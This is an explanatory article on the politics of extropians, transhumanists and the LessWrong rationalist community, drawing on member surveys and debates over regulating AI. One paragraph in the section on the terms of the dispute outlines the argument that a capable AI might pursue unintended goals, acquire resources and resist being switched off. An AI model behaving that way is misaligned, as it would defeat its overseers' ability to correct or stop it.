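# The politics of rationalists and libertarian transhumanists, and their views on AI risk

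## Who are the rationalists and the libertarian transhumanists?

The rationalist community is a loose group that formed from 2009 around the website LessWrong and a handful of related blogs, above all Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten (ACX). Its members try to form more accurate beliefs and make better decisions, using ideas from probability theory, economics and the psychology of cognitive bias (systematic errors in judgement). Libertarian transhumanists are an older group. Transhumanists believe that people may and should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and disease, and the movement's libertarian wing, the extropians of the 1990s, wanted the state not to interfere. Several people belonged to both groups, and much of the early argument about whether advanced AI might be dangerous took place within them.

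### From *Extropy* to Astral Codex Ten

Max More, a philosopher from Bristol, moved from Oxford to Los Angeles in 1987 to take a doctorate. There he met another graduate student, who wrote as T.O. Morrow, and in August or September 1988 they published the first issue of a magazine, *Extropy*. They printed 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the movement. The magazine covered life extension, machine intelligence, space travel and "uploading", the copying of a mind into a computer. They added an email list in 1991, held a first conference in 1994 and started a website in 1996, which replaced the paper magazine a year later. "Extropy" was the editors' word for the opposite of entropy. *The Politics of Transhumanism* lists their hopes for extropy, which ranged from longer lives to "spontaneous order", an economist's term for order that nobody plans.

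*The Tommorow People*, a 1995 story in The Observer, described the extropians as a loose association of computer programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians. Its reporter met them in a crowded apartment in Culver City, California. The story called Robin Hanson the leading thinker at the extropians' magazine. Hanson wanted to speed up science with "idea futures", markets in which people bet on whether a claim will turn out true, and had theories about how uploading would change the world. He later became an economist at George Mason University, and he is one of the clearest personal links between the extropians and the rationalists.

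Extropians were only one group of transhumanists. *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998) presents extropianism as one "brand" of transhumanism. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997), in a message to fellow transhumanists titled *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, counted separate groups in Sweden and the Netherlands and said he would soon meet David Pearce to plan a British one. His later paper *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traces transhumanism's roots to long before the extropians, describing the desire for new capacities as being as old as the species. From 2005 he directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied threats to humanity's survival until it closed in April 2024.

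Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, got his start on the extropians' email list as a teenager. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The "singularity" is the moment when machines smarter than people begin to drive progress faster than anyone can foresee. The institute became known for its work on "friendly AI", an attempt to design a system whose goals would stay good for people however capable it became. By 2023 or 2024 its leaders had concluded that human extinction was the default result of further AI development, and they turned towards policy and public persuasion.

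The rationalist community proper grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog that opened in 2006 with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main writers. Over the next three years, Yudkowsky published a long series of essays on reasoning there, known as the Sequences. He launched LessWrong as a spin-off on 1 February 2009. His novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he posted online in instalments between 2010 and 2015, also drew many people to the community. Even in 2023, more of LessWrong's survey respondents (28.5%) had found the site through the novel than through any other route. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches the community's techniques in workshops, was founded in 2012.

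Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area, wrote for LessWrong and ran its surveys before starting his own blog, Slate Star Codex, in February 2013. Many others from LessWrong also set up elsewhere, and by 2016 the organisers of the site's survey had renamed it the "Diaspora Survey", according to LessWrong's *Surveys* index. Alexander took his blog down in June 2020 and returned in January 2021 under the name Astral Codex Ten. The blog covers medicine, politics, philosophy and much else, so someone can be a long-time reader without caring about AI.

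Effective altruism (EA), a name that dates from 2011, developed alongside these movements. Its founders, including the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, drew on Peter Singer's argument that distance does not lessen a duty to help. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a donation or a career. Many of them give to global health or campaign for farm animals, causes with no special tie to LessWrong. Others work on threats to human survival, a concern they share with the rationalists. Ord worked at Bostrom's institute, which shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

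### How far the groups overlap

The best figures on membership come from the 2023 LessWrong survey, which drew 558 responses. Asked whether they belonged to effective altruism, 28% of those who answered said yes, 35% said "sorta", and 37% said no. Asked the same about the Slate Star Codex and ACX community, 34% said yes, 34% said "sorta", and 32% said no. The next year's survey, which drew 279 responses, had similar results, with a slightly smaller share of effective altruists.

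So the typical LessWrong respondent belongs at least partly to one of the neighbouring groups, and for each group, about a third of respondents are clearly outside it. The groups differ so much in size that the overlap makes up a different share of each. *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 respondents. The LessWrong survey of the same winter had 279, so even if all of them had also taken the ACX survey, they would have made up less than 5% of its sample.

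Transhumanism is harder to measure. One rough sign is interest in cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them, which extropians were enthusiastic about from the start. In 2023, under 5% of LessWrong survey respondents had signed up for it or were finishing the paperwork. Another 29% said they would like to but had not got round to it or could not do it where they lived. That is a lot of sympathy for a very unusual practice, but it falls well short of showing that the rationalists and the extropians are the same group.

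Some critics treat the groups as one. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of ideologies that includes transhumanism, extropianism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future matters greatly to what people should do now. The groups do share a lineage, since the same names recur from 1995 onwards. But shared ancestry is weak evidence of what a newcomer to LessWrong in 2023, who may never have heard of Max More, believed about taxes or the regulation of AI.

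### Who counts as a member?

Nobody keeps a membership list, and many people are unsure whether they belong. Even among those who chose to take the 2024 LessWrong survey, only 45% of those who answered the question said they belonged to the LessWrong community, while 42% chose "sorta" and 12% said no.

Who counts as a rationalist depends partly on how active a person has to be on LessWrong. In 2023 more than two-fifths of survey respondents had never written a comment on the site, while 23.5% had written at least one post that reached its front page. The second figure is surely too high for the readership as a whole. When it rose to 27% in 2024, the organiser, who goes by the name Screwtape, did not believe it described LessWrong's users and attributed it to the kind of person who takes the survey. Committed members are more likely to complete a long questionnaire. If readers, commenters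 and prominent authors differ in their politics, no single answer describes what rationalists think, and a survey mixes the groups' views in unknown proportions.

Newspaper accounts of rationalists tend to describe the San Francisco Bay Area, with its shared houses and AI companies, but 82.5% of respondents to the 2023 survey had never visited the community there, and only 27 people had spent years in it. About half of respondents lived outside the United States. Only about 16% worked in or studied AI, although a further 35% were in practical computing jobs such as programming. The staff of AI-safety organisations are a different population. Some came through LessWrong and others came from university machine-learning departments with no interest in it, so no survey of a website's visitors samples them properly.

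Turnout has also varied widely, from 3,083 people in 2016 to 61 in 2020, which makes trends hard to trust. As of June 2026, LessWrong's index listed no results for the census that opened in December 2025. Researchers therefore often rely on the larger ACX survey. Screwtape (2025), in *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, admitted to "mostly going to shrug" at the possible differences between the two groups and treated either as a reasonable approximation of the rationalist community. That may do little harm for questions about age or schooling, but it is riskier for politics, since Alexander often writes about politics and attracts readers who come for that.

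### The terms of the dispute

Existential risk from AI is the chance that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future. It is a narrower worry than job losses, biased decisions or fraud, which a society can recover from. The usual argument goes in steps. Developers may build systems that outperform people at planning, science and persuasion. Because they train such a system rather than writing out its goals, it may end up pursuing something they did not intend. Having more resources and not being switched off are useful for almost any goal, so the system would have reason to resist correction. If it is capable enough, people would fail to stop it and would not get a second try. A person can reject the conclusion by rejecting any one step, for instance by holding that progress will be gradual enough for developers to catch their mistakes. People could also cause a disaster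 by using an obedient AI to build a weapon or seize power.

Governments have five main ways to regulate AI against such dangers:

- **Disclosure.** Developers must publish their safety plans or report accidents, and remain free to build what they like.
- **Testing.** Someone, perhaps an outside laboratory, must check a system for dangerous abilities before or after its release.
- **Licensing.** A developer may not build or sell a system above some threshold until an agency gives permission, as with a new drug.
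- **Liability.** Courts make a developer pay for the harm its system does. No official has to approve anything beforehand, but the threat of damages is of little use against a disaster that leaves no courts.
- **Moratorium.** A law or treaty forbids everyone to build AI above a certain level of capability or computing power.

These differ in how much they leave to officials' judgement and in whether the state acts before or after harm occurs. Someone can favour the first and detest the third, so an observer learns little by asking whether a person is "for regulation".

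The word "liberal" is also ambiguous. In the United States a liberal is left of centre and usually supports welfare programmes and the regulation of business along with civil liberties. In much of Europe the word still has its older sense, and a liberal party may be the one that wants lower taxes and freer markets. Americans often call that position "classical liberalism". The LessWrong survey lists "liberal", "libertarian" and "social democrat" as separate answers for respondents from dozens of countries, so a German and a Californian who tick the same box may disagree about most economic questions. Some respondents evidently noticed the ambiguity, since "classical liberal" and "social liberal" were both common answers when people described their politics in their own words in the 2024 survey.

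Libertarians take the older liberal tradition furthest. They want a small state, in many versions limited to courts, police and defence, with most other matters left to markets and voluntary agreement. They argue for this in two ways. Deontological libertarians hold that people have rights which no one may violate, whatever the benefit. The best-known defence of this position is Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). On this view, a tax or a licence is a threat of force against someone who has harmed nobody, and it would be wrong even if it worked. Consequentialist libertarians oppose state action because it usually turns out badly. Officials know less than the people whose lives they direct, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued, and regulated firms have a strong motive to bend the rules in their own favour.

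Deontological and consequentialist libertarians can disagree about AI, for example over a law that requires a licence to train a very large model. A deontologist will ask whether training the model endangers other people. If it does, stopping the developer may count as self-defence, though rights theorists have never settled how much risk one person may impose on another. A consequentialist will ask whether the licensing agency would prevent more harm than it caused, and a high enough chance of extinction could outweigh a long-held distrust of agencies. Consequentialist reasoning is probably more common among rationalists. In 2023, 64% of LessWrong survey respondents leaned towards consequentialism as a moral theory and 5.5% towards deontology, although the published totals do not show how the libertarians among them answered.

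## How libertarian were the transhumanists?

The extropians were mostly libertarians, and Max More wrote libertarian ideas into their doctrine. Transhumanists as a whole were more mixed, and by the mid-2000s their largest organisation had more members on the left than on the libertarian right. Much of this history comes from James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut and wrote *The Politics of Transhumanism* in 2001 and 2002. Hughes was a socialist, an officer of that transhumanist organisation and an opponent of the extropians' politics, so the extropians' own writings are an important check on his account.

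### The doctrine of spontaneous order

More set out the extropians' beliefs in the Extropian Principles, which he revised several times. In the early 1990s there were five. "Boundless expansion" meant seeking more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and an end to political and other limits on what people can become. "Self-transformation" meant improving oneself through reason and experiment, and eventually by altering body and brain. "Dynamic optimism" meant a hopeful outlook that leads to action, and "intelligent technology" meant using science to overcome limits set by biology and environment. The fifth, "spontaneous order", was the political principle. In the version posted to the email list in 1996, More supported "decentralized, voluntaristic social coordination processes", along with tolerance, personal responsibility and individual liberty. That year he also replied to a subscriber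 who had joined in August 1991 and remembered an earlier version with "Cooperative Diversity" in place of "spontaneous order".

The idea came largely from Friedrich Hayek. A market price reflects what millions of buyers and sellers know about their own needs and costs, and no planner could collect all that knowledge. By responding to prices, people end up cooperating with strangers, although nobody designed the result. More took this further in *Order Without Orderers*, a 1991 essay for *Extropy*. A designed order, he argued, can be only as complex as its designer can grasp and control, while a spontaneous order can reach any degree of complexity. In his view, people who complain about the "chaos of the market" miss the order in it because they expect to see somebody in charge. The argument had an obvious appeal for transhumanists, who expected technology to make society far more complicated.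 If More was right, central planners would fall further and further behind.

In the same year the magazine ran an essay by More's co-editor, T.O. Morrow, on "privately produced law". The concept came from David Friedman. As an anarcho-capitalist, he would abolish the state and leave even police and courts to the market. In his scheme people buy protection from competing firms. Because fighting is expensive, the firms agree in advance on private courts to settle disputes between their customers, and law develops from those agreements. More had already published "Deep Anarchy: An Eliminativist View of 'The State'" in 1990. (An eliminativist about the state holds that it does not really exist.) Both men were exploring positions well beyond the small state that most libertarians want.

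More also applied the doctrine to the environment. In a 1995 interview with the Ottawa Citizen, he suggested that private ownership of resources, even of the air, would help protect it. Natasha Vita-More, an artist who married him, won a local office in Los Angeles for the Green Party in 1992. She left halfway through her two-year term because she found the Greens "too far left" and too preoccupied with the environment.

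### Why More dropped it

Version 3.0 of the Principles dropped "spontaneous order." Hughes dates the change to 2000 and links it to non-libertarians joining the discussion and, presumably, to More's growing maturity. More's messages to the list suggest that it happened earlier and also had other reasons.

In August 1996 More wrote that he had been thinking of removing the principle of spontaneous order for well over a year. He said that most people could not understand it without a theoretical background, and that it might suggest extropians liked every such order and everything it produced. Subscribers were unsure what the term covered. Jeff Dee wrote that it made him think of evolution and complexity theory, but that extropians seemed to mean a kind of society. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, replied that society was just the application that interested extropians most, or at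 least the one that produced the most postings.

More was still defending markets in September 1998, when he told the list that he wanted to keep the more explicit pro-market statement in his new draft because it set extropianism apart from other kinds of transhumanism. But in October he announced that he was dropping "any talk of markets as fundamental". He now held that even an economy without money would be compatible with the principles if someone could make it work and if it preserved freedom, experimentation and improvement. On 21 October, More (1998) reported in *Extropian Principles 3.0* that "Open Society" had replaced "Spontaneous Order".

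Under the new heading, More favoured free speech, the rule of law and decentralised power, and preferred exchange to compulsion. He also denied that extropianism was "libertarian", and wrote that it could fit several kinds of liberal society, though not a theocracy or a dictatorship.

Hughes was not convinced. He pointed to the books on economics and society that More recommended alongside version 3.0, which he thought suggested an anarcho-capitalist outlook. The list was pro-market, but the only writer on it who wanted to abolish the state was Friedman, who wrote *The Machinery of Freedom*. Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* accepts a state-provided minimum for the poor, and Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* defends democracy and gradual reform by governments. The other writers were Ronald Coase, an economist who studied why firms exist; Kevin Kelly, who wrote about self-organising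 systems; and Julian Simon, an economist who denied that the world was running out of resources.

Hughes had better evidence about the extropians who used the email list. In a poll of participants in February and March 2002, 56% described themselves as "libertarian" or "anarchist/self-governance". Another 18% chose "US-style liberal to left", 5% were American-style conservatives or moderates, 7% were apolitical and 15% chose "Other". Hughes described this last group as mostly minarchists, libertarians who accept a minimal state. If that is right, up to 71% were libertarians or anarchists of some kind. Hughes did not report how many people answered, and the 56% may include anarchists who opposed capitalism. Still, libertarians outnumbered the left by roughly three to one.

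### A broader organisation

Sandberg had argued in 1994 that transhumanism had no fixed place in politics and that people attached it to the views they already held. He thought extropianism was the best-known version because it had organised its followers so well, and that this had made transhumanists on the internet lean towards it.

Nick Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in 1997 or 1998 (accounts differ) to make room for other views. Bostrom, Pearce, Sandberg and the feminist Kathryn Aegis had the most influence on its two founding documents, the Transhumanist Declaration and a long list of frequently asked questions. The drafters declined to support any party or political platform. They also addressed the worry that only the rich could afford enhancements. They wrote that a society which found the resulting inequality unacceptable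 should redistribute wealth, for instance through taxes and free services, instead of banning the technology. A strict libertarian would have shared their opposition to bans but rejected the taxes.

The two organisations were rivals, but they overlapped. More contributed to the WTA's documents, the Extropy Institute became an affiliate after what Hughes calls a tense start, and More and Vita-More later served as honorary vice-chairs.

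In an early dispute, some transhumanists extended libertarian tolerance to neo-Nazis. In 2000 Hughes revealed that a neo-Nazi website had joined a ring of linked transhumanist sites. Most participants abhorred its views, but some argued that free speech should protect any self-described transhumanist. The ring's owner closed the whole ring rather than expel the site. The WTA, by contrast, voted in early 2002 that doctrines of racial supremacy were incompatible with transhumanism and that groups which held them were unwelcome.

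### What the member surveys found

By January 2006 some extropians were complaining that the WTA had become socialist. Hughes, by then its executive director, replied on their list with *Politics of the WTA* (Hughes 2006), which gave the results of two member surveys with the question "How would you describe your politics?" In the first survey 23% of members chose one of five labels that he grouped as libertarian, and in the 2005 survey 22% did. The labels he grouped as socialist or progressive were chosen by 35% and then 38%, and conservatives made up 4% and then 2%. Most of the rest were moderate, apolitical, or "upwingers", who wanted a political system that does not exist yet.

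In *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views*, Hughes (2007) reports that more than 1,100 members answered the two surveys, about 45% of them in the United States. He dates the first survey to 2004 in that paper but to 2003 in his message to the extropians.

The comparison depends on who counts as a libertarian. Hughes's libertarian group included "European Liberals" (6% and 7%), many of whom would be considered centrists in their own countries. He also grouped "libertarian socialists" and "left anarchists" with the socialists, though some of them might have chosen "anarchist/self-governance" in the extropian poll. Counting all of these people as libertarians raises the WTA's share to 32% in both surveys, still far below the extropians' 56%.

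Hughes later claimed that left-wing members had outnumbered libertarians and conservatives by two to one in surveys from 2003, 2005 and 2007. His own table does not support this for 2003, when the left led by 35% to 27%, or for 2005, when it led by 38% to 24%. The claim may be closer to true for 2007, when 16% of respondents chose "technoprogressive", a label for left-leaning transhumanists that the earlier tables lacked. In 2009 Hughes put 40% to 50% of transhumanists on the left and a quarter on the economic right. His emphasis changed with his opponents, and when answering the extropians in 2006 he had stressed that the left made up less than 40% of the membership.

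In July 2012, an online survey funded by the transhumanist organisation Terasem Movement drew 818 responses in nine days. Pellissier (2012) reported in *Transhumanists* that 32.7% of respondents were liberal, 27.4% libertarian, 16.9% socialist, 15.6% moderate and 4.2% Marxist. He had found many respondents through the social-media followers of a few well-connected transhumanists, so the sample was not random. He remarked that politics was the only subject on which transhumanists had no overwhelming majority.

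| Survey | Responses | Libertarian | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extropian email list, 2002 | Not reported | 56%, including anarchists | 18% |
| WTA members, 2003 or 2004 | Over 1,100 with the next survey | 23% | 35% |
| WTA members, 2005 | See above | 22% | 38% |
| Terasem online survey, 2012 | 818 | 27% | 54%, including all "liberals" |

Outside critics thought the movement was more libertarian than these figures suggest. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against human genetic enhancement, wrote that most transhumanists embraced libertarian social and political values. The left-wing blog post *james hughes flogs for robot cult* (2009) accused Hughes of claiming that the movement supported a basic income when very few transhumanists did. The surveys mostly support Hughes on economics, although the transhumanists who wrote and spoke most may have been more libertarian than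 the survey respondents.

The critics were largely right about personal freedom. In the WTA's 2005 survey, 95% of respondents said people have a right to use technology to extend their capacities, and 94% said openness to new technology works better than trying to ban it. Socialists and libertarians in the movement disagreed about taxes and safety rules, but hardly anyone wanted to ban new technology.

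### Extinction and Bill Joy

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, tested that consensus in April 2000 when he published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine. Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and intelligent robots were a new kind of danger because their products could copy themselves. Unlike guns, an engineered plague can multiply on its own, and so might a swarm of tiny machines. He concluded that the world should "relinquish" these technologies, which meant a worldwide ban, even on research.

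Leading extropians treated Joy as a political enemy. In 2001 Vita-More announced the Progress Action Coalition, a group to fight opponents of technology. The group described these opponents as ranging from Joy to Greenpeace and the Green party for which Vita-More had once held office. That June, Greg Burch told the extropians' conference that they were "completely encircled" and that open conflict was unavoidable on three fronts, "religious, Green and socialist". Joy had spent his career in the computer industry and did not clearly fit any of these categories.

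According to Hughes, people on the extropian list sometimes discussed catastrophes, but usually dismissed them as easy to fix or as acceptable given the rewards. He thought belief in the singularity encouraged this, because someone who expects the world to be suddenly transformed sees little need to organise or legislate. In the 2002 poll, the average respondent expected the next great upheaval in 2017. Hughes also quoted Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher on the extropian board, who said that what people did was irrelevant because they would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

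Moravec's remark is chilling, but Hughes made the extropians sound more uniform than they were. Eliezer Yudkowsky started out on their email list, and Bostrom, who had long debated with extropians, published a paper in 2001 on the ways humanity could go extinct. Hughes also wrote that extropians would accept only market solutions to such threats. That claim is more plausible, because their principles were hostile to central control. Max More later turned their attitude into a "proactionary principle" for judging new technology.

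The Transhumanist Declaration, begun in 1998, dealt with extinction before Joy did. In clause 5 it said it would be tragic if people lost the benefits of technology through "ill-motivated technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions", or if intelligent life died out in a disaster or war involving advanced technologies. In clause 6 it asked for forums where people could debate what to do, and for "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented". This left room for regulation without calling for any, and clause 3 said that openness would probably work better than bans. The WTA was more specific about AI a few years later. According to First Things' *should machines one day be given the right to vote* (2005), its board agreed unanimously that any AI system powerful enough to pose a risk must have adequate safeguards.

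It is harder to tell how worried ordinary members were. In the WTA's 2007 survey, almost a third expected new technologies to cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds (2008), a critic of the movement, cited this result in *Transhumanists as Nihilists* and took it to mean that they expected something terrible, but some may only have meant a very large upheaval. In the Terasem survey, fewer than 4% predicted that humans would be extinct within a century, while 56.5% expected accelerating progress followed by a singularity.

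### The technoprogressive case and a libertarian reply

Hughes wanted governments to manage these dangers. He first called his position "democratic transhumanism" and later "technoprogressivism". In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) argued that attitudes to biotechnology were becoming a new dimension of politics alongside the economic and cultural ones, so a person could want both a welfare state and radical life extension.

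Hughes argued mainly that frightened voters may ban a technology outright, and that they are less likely to be frightened if an accountable agency checks that it is safe and everyone can get it. Trade unions, for instance, resist automation less when their members can count on retraining and a safety net. He therefore expected regulation to help innovation in the long run, even though it would slow it at first. In *Democratic Transhumanism*, Hughes (2006) allowed that states and regulators might be "on their way out" and said he would welcome a better way to do their work, but he saw no substitute yet.

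Ronald Bailey, a libertarian science writer, answered him in *Trans-Human Expressway*, a review of Hughes's book *Citizen Cyborg* in Reason. He argued that liberal democracy began by taking questions about the meaning of life out of politics, and that a majority has no more right to vote on a neighbour's enhancements than on the neighbour's sex life. He also objected that Germany, France, Sweden and Britain, the social democracies Hughes admired, had outlawed various kinds of reproductive and genetic technology, while private research remained legal in the United States. Hughes wanted United Nations agencies to regulate technology worldwide, but the UN had just passed a resolution against human cloning. Bailey added that elected politicians, not corporations, had ordered the forced sterilisations of the American eugenics programme.

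The evidence about bans is awkward for Hughes because it comes from the countries he holds up as models. But Bailey was defending choices that mostly affect the person who makes them, or that person's children. His appeal to privacy doesn't help much with technologies that could kill people who never agreed to use them, which were the kind Joy had written about.

Hughes later took up AI directly in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (2013). He argued that AI would probably change society through many accumulating effects rather than one sudden leap, giving democracies time to act. He dismissed as "hand-waving" the idea that only a friendly superhuman AI could protect people from a hostile one. He also acknowledged that controlling AI might do harm, and asked whether his side would support international police action against unsafe AI when similar efforts against other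 weapons had led to the invasion of Iraq. An off-switch for the internet, he noted, might stop a dangerous program but would also help governments such as China's to censor.

That essay drew on a 2013 survey by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which Hughes and Bostrom had founded. Of the more than 400 respondents, 48% called themselves technoprogressive. Respondents could pick several labels, and 69% of the technoprogressives also chose a liberal or social democratic one, while 14% chose a libertarian one. The libertarian share surprised Hughes, because "technoprogressive" had begun as a criticism of libertarian transhumanism. These figures describe the audience of a left-leaning institute and cannot be compared directly with the WTA's. But the survey does cast doubt on his view that the singularity naturally appeals to libertarians, since 58% of its radical leftists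 supported "singularitarianism", against 45% of everyone else. IEET's *What Do Technoprogressives Believe in 2017?* (2017) found that technoprogressives had since moved slightly towards the radical left, with far fewer choosing "liberal" or "US Democrat".

### Who runs organised transhumanism now?

Hughes maintains that the libertarians took back the main organisation, the WTA, which renamed itself Humanity+ in 2009. By his account, libertarians and believers in a coming singularity campaigned that year to take over its board and pushed out the left. Their allies included Patri Friedman, David Friedman's son and a promoter of self-governing cities at sea. Hughes says they then dominated the movement with the help of money from the investor Peter Thiel. He was on the losing side, and the winners may have seen the takeover as an ordinary election. There is little sign that the members also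 became more libertarian. Libertarians made up 27% of the Terasem sample three years later, and Hughes continued to describe most transhumanists as left-leaning.

The old rivals still had separate institutions in 2026. Vita-More was executive director of Humanity+, and Hughes headed the IEET. The United States also has a Transhumanist Party, which Zoltan Istvan founded in October 2014 and Gennady Stolyarov II now chairs. It is a "big tent" open to technoprogressives, extropians and libertarians. It holds no governorship and no seat in Congress or in any state legislature.

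## What do surveys say about rationalists' politics?

Most people who take LessWrong's surveys place themselves left of centre. In 2024, 36% of those who chose a political label called themselves liberal, and another 20.5% chose "social democrat" or "socialist". Libertarians made up 27.5% and conservatives 5%. The organisers have asked some version of this question since 2009, but they have changed the list of answers several times and turnout has varied widely.

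| Year | Respondents | Liberal | Libertarian | Social democratic or socialist | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 38.4% | 45% | 12.3% | 4.3% |
| 2011 | 1,090 | – | 32.3% | – | – |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 36% | 30.3% | 27.5% | 3% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 35.5% | 26.7% | 30.7% | 3.9% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 27.7% | 25.2% | 38.9% | 4.5% |
| 2022 | 186 | 27.3% | 33.9% | 23.0% | 1.8% |
| 2023 | 558 | 32.3% | 25.2% | 28.6% | 2.0% |
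| 2024 | 279 | 36.4% | 27.5% | 20.5% | 5.0% |

The table leaves out 2016, 2017 and 2020, and has only the libertarian share for 2011. The percentages for 2012 to 2014 are out of all respondents, including those who skipped the question, which lowers the libertarian share by less than a percentage point. From 2022 "social democrat" and "socialist" were separate answers, so the last three rows combine them. The table stops at the 2024 survey, whose results Screwtape posted on LessWrong in March 2025. Screwtape has run the survey since 2022 and planned to analyse the December 2025 census in late January 2026.

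Libertarians were the largest group in 2009 and 2022, but each of those surveys had fewer than 200 respondents. The best-measured change in the series is the drop in libertarians' share from 32.3% in 2011 to 25.2% in 2014. More than a thousand people responded each time, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it could have happened without many libertarians changing their minds, because the site was growing and newcomers may have been less libertarian than its first readers. A quarter of the 2014 respondents had found LessWrong through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, whereas the earliest users came from a blog that an economist had helped write.

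### What the labels hide

In 2014, Scott Alexander, who ran the survey at the time, renamed the "socialist" answer "social democratic" but kept its description. The share choosing it rose from 30.7% to 38.9%, while the "liberal" share fell from 35.5% to 27.7% and the libertarian share hardly changed. About 8% of respondents apparently accepted the description but not the word "socialist".

"Libertarian" has a similar problem, because anarchists and some socialists used the word long before American defenders of free markets did. One LessWrong user, a libertarian socialist, chose "socialist" in 2011 because the examples on the form showed that "libertarian" meant the pro-market kind. Without them, the user would have chosen "libertarian". The share of socialists roughly doubled between 2009 and 2011, and the user wondered whether other libertarian socialists explained part of the rise. Later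 organisers dropped the descriptions, so the label is ambiguous again.

Even among people who accept its pro-market meaning, the label "libertarian" covers a wide range of views. In 2014 Alexander also offered a longer list of labels, from which 192 people chose "left-libertarian" and 164 chose plain "libertarian". Their total, 356, is close to the 379 who had chosen "libertarian" on the short list. Another 41 called themselves futarchists, supporters of Robin Hanson's proposal that voters choose a country's goals and betting markets determine the policies to reach them.

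An informal poll on LessWrong divided the options even more finely, into twelve. The most popular, with 37 people or 31% of the total, was "left libertarian, moderate non-US liberal, or 'liberaltarian'". (Liberaltarians combine free markets with a welfare state.) The option for American-style liberals, progressives and social democrats came second, with 33. Only 11 people, about 9%, chose the option for anarcho-capitalists and minarchists. The sample was small and not random, but the result is a reason not to assume that a quarter of the community would abolish the welfare state.

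Party membership is also a poor guide to respondents' politics. In 2014, 221 respondents belonged to the Democratic Party, 55 to the Republican Party and 26 to the Libertarian Party. Many of the 379 self-described libertarians lived outside the United States and had no such party to join, but many of the Americans must have been Democrats or belonged to no party. When Screwtape restricted the historical series to Americans, the share of libertarians fell and the share of social democrats rose, which is surprising because libertarianism is so often seen as especially American.

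None of the short lists included an option for centrists. In 2023 Screwtape added a separate box where people could write their own label, and 17 wrote "centrist" and 16 wrote "none". About four were Georgists, who want to tax the value of land instead of work or buildings. When asked to describe their politics at length, many respondents began with "liberal, but" or "libertarian, but".

In the 2022 survey, Screwtape accidentally let people type their own answer under "Other" on the main question, and later suspected that this had split the vote and put libertarians first. The 2023 survey removed the write-ins, and liberals led again. But the mistake cannot explain the whole result, because only ten people used the box in 2022. Even if all ten had chosen "liberal" instead, there would have been 55 liberals and 56 libertarians.

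*2022 Survey Results* also contains some clerical errors. It lists two Republicans in one place and seven in another, and it reverses the numbers of voters and non-voters between two tables. Both party counts include 36 Democrats, so Democrats far outnumber Republicans either way.

### Taxes, wages and trust in government

Questions about particular policies avoid some of these problems. In 2014 respondents rated whether taxes and the minimum wage should be lower or higher, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.14 for taxes and 3.21 for the minimum wage, both close to the midpoint of 3, so the typical respondent wanted neither large cuts nor large increases.

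Respondents were divided on both questions, which the averages don't show. On each question, at least a quarter answered 2 or below and at least a quarter answered 4 or above. The two answers had a correlation of 0.59 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). People who wanted higher taxes usually wanted a higher minimum wage too, much as they would in the wider electorate.

Respondents were more united on some other subjects. Out of 5, the average scores were 3.94 for a basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone), 4.0 for open immigration and 4.38 for abortion rights. Support for a basic income, which requires a lot of public spending, seems at odds with the community's image as hostile to redistribution. A basic income also scored well above the minimum wage, which suggests that many respondents would rather the state gave poor people cash than told employers what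 to pay. Some libertarian economists, including Milton Friedman, have held a version of that view.

By 2022 the averages on taxes and the minimum wage had fallen to 2.7 and 2.8, just below the midpoint. Average support was 3.7 for a basic income and 4.1 for open immigration.

Doubts about government extend well beyond the self-described libertarians. In 2023, 394 people rated the statement "The government knows well how to balance costs and benefits" on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), and the average was 2.0. Libertarians were about a quarter of that year's sample, so even if all of them had answered 1, everyone else would have averaged only about 2.3. Respondents didn't especially trust business either. They leaned slightly towards agreeing that profit-seeking companies buy up competitors that pay better and then cut wages, and that governments rescue powerful people from their bad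 investments.

A year later Screwtape asked whether power should be more centralised or more dispersed. Of 215 respondents, 61% favoured dispersing it and 8% favoured centralising it. The question did not mention the state, so a social democrat who dislikes large corporations could have given the same answer as a libertarian who dislikes government.

Libertarians also seem to meet little hostility from other rationalists. When Screwtape asked in 2024 which political identity people found hardest to empathise with, only four out of 215 named libertarians and seven named liberals, while 48 named communists, 47 reactionaries and 22 conservatives. This suggests that liberals, social democrats and libertarians in the community regard one another as reasonable and disagree mainly with people whose politics are more extreme. It may also help explain why visitors sometimes overestimate how many libertarians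 there are.

### How much of the change is noise?

The smaller surveys can't establish much, as the apparent swing between 2022 and 2023 shows. Libertarians were 33.9% of the people who answered the political question in 2022 (56 of 165) and 25.2% in 2023 (124 of 493).

If each survey were a random sample of the community, the usual margin of error would be about twice the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share and n is the number of respondents. That gives roughly 7 points either way for 2022, a range of 27% to 41%, and about 4 points either way for 2023, a range of 21% to 29%. The ranges overlap, so a steady share of about 28% would fit both surveys.

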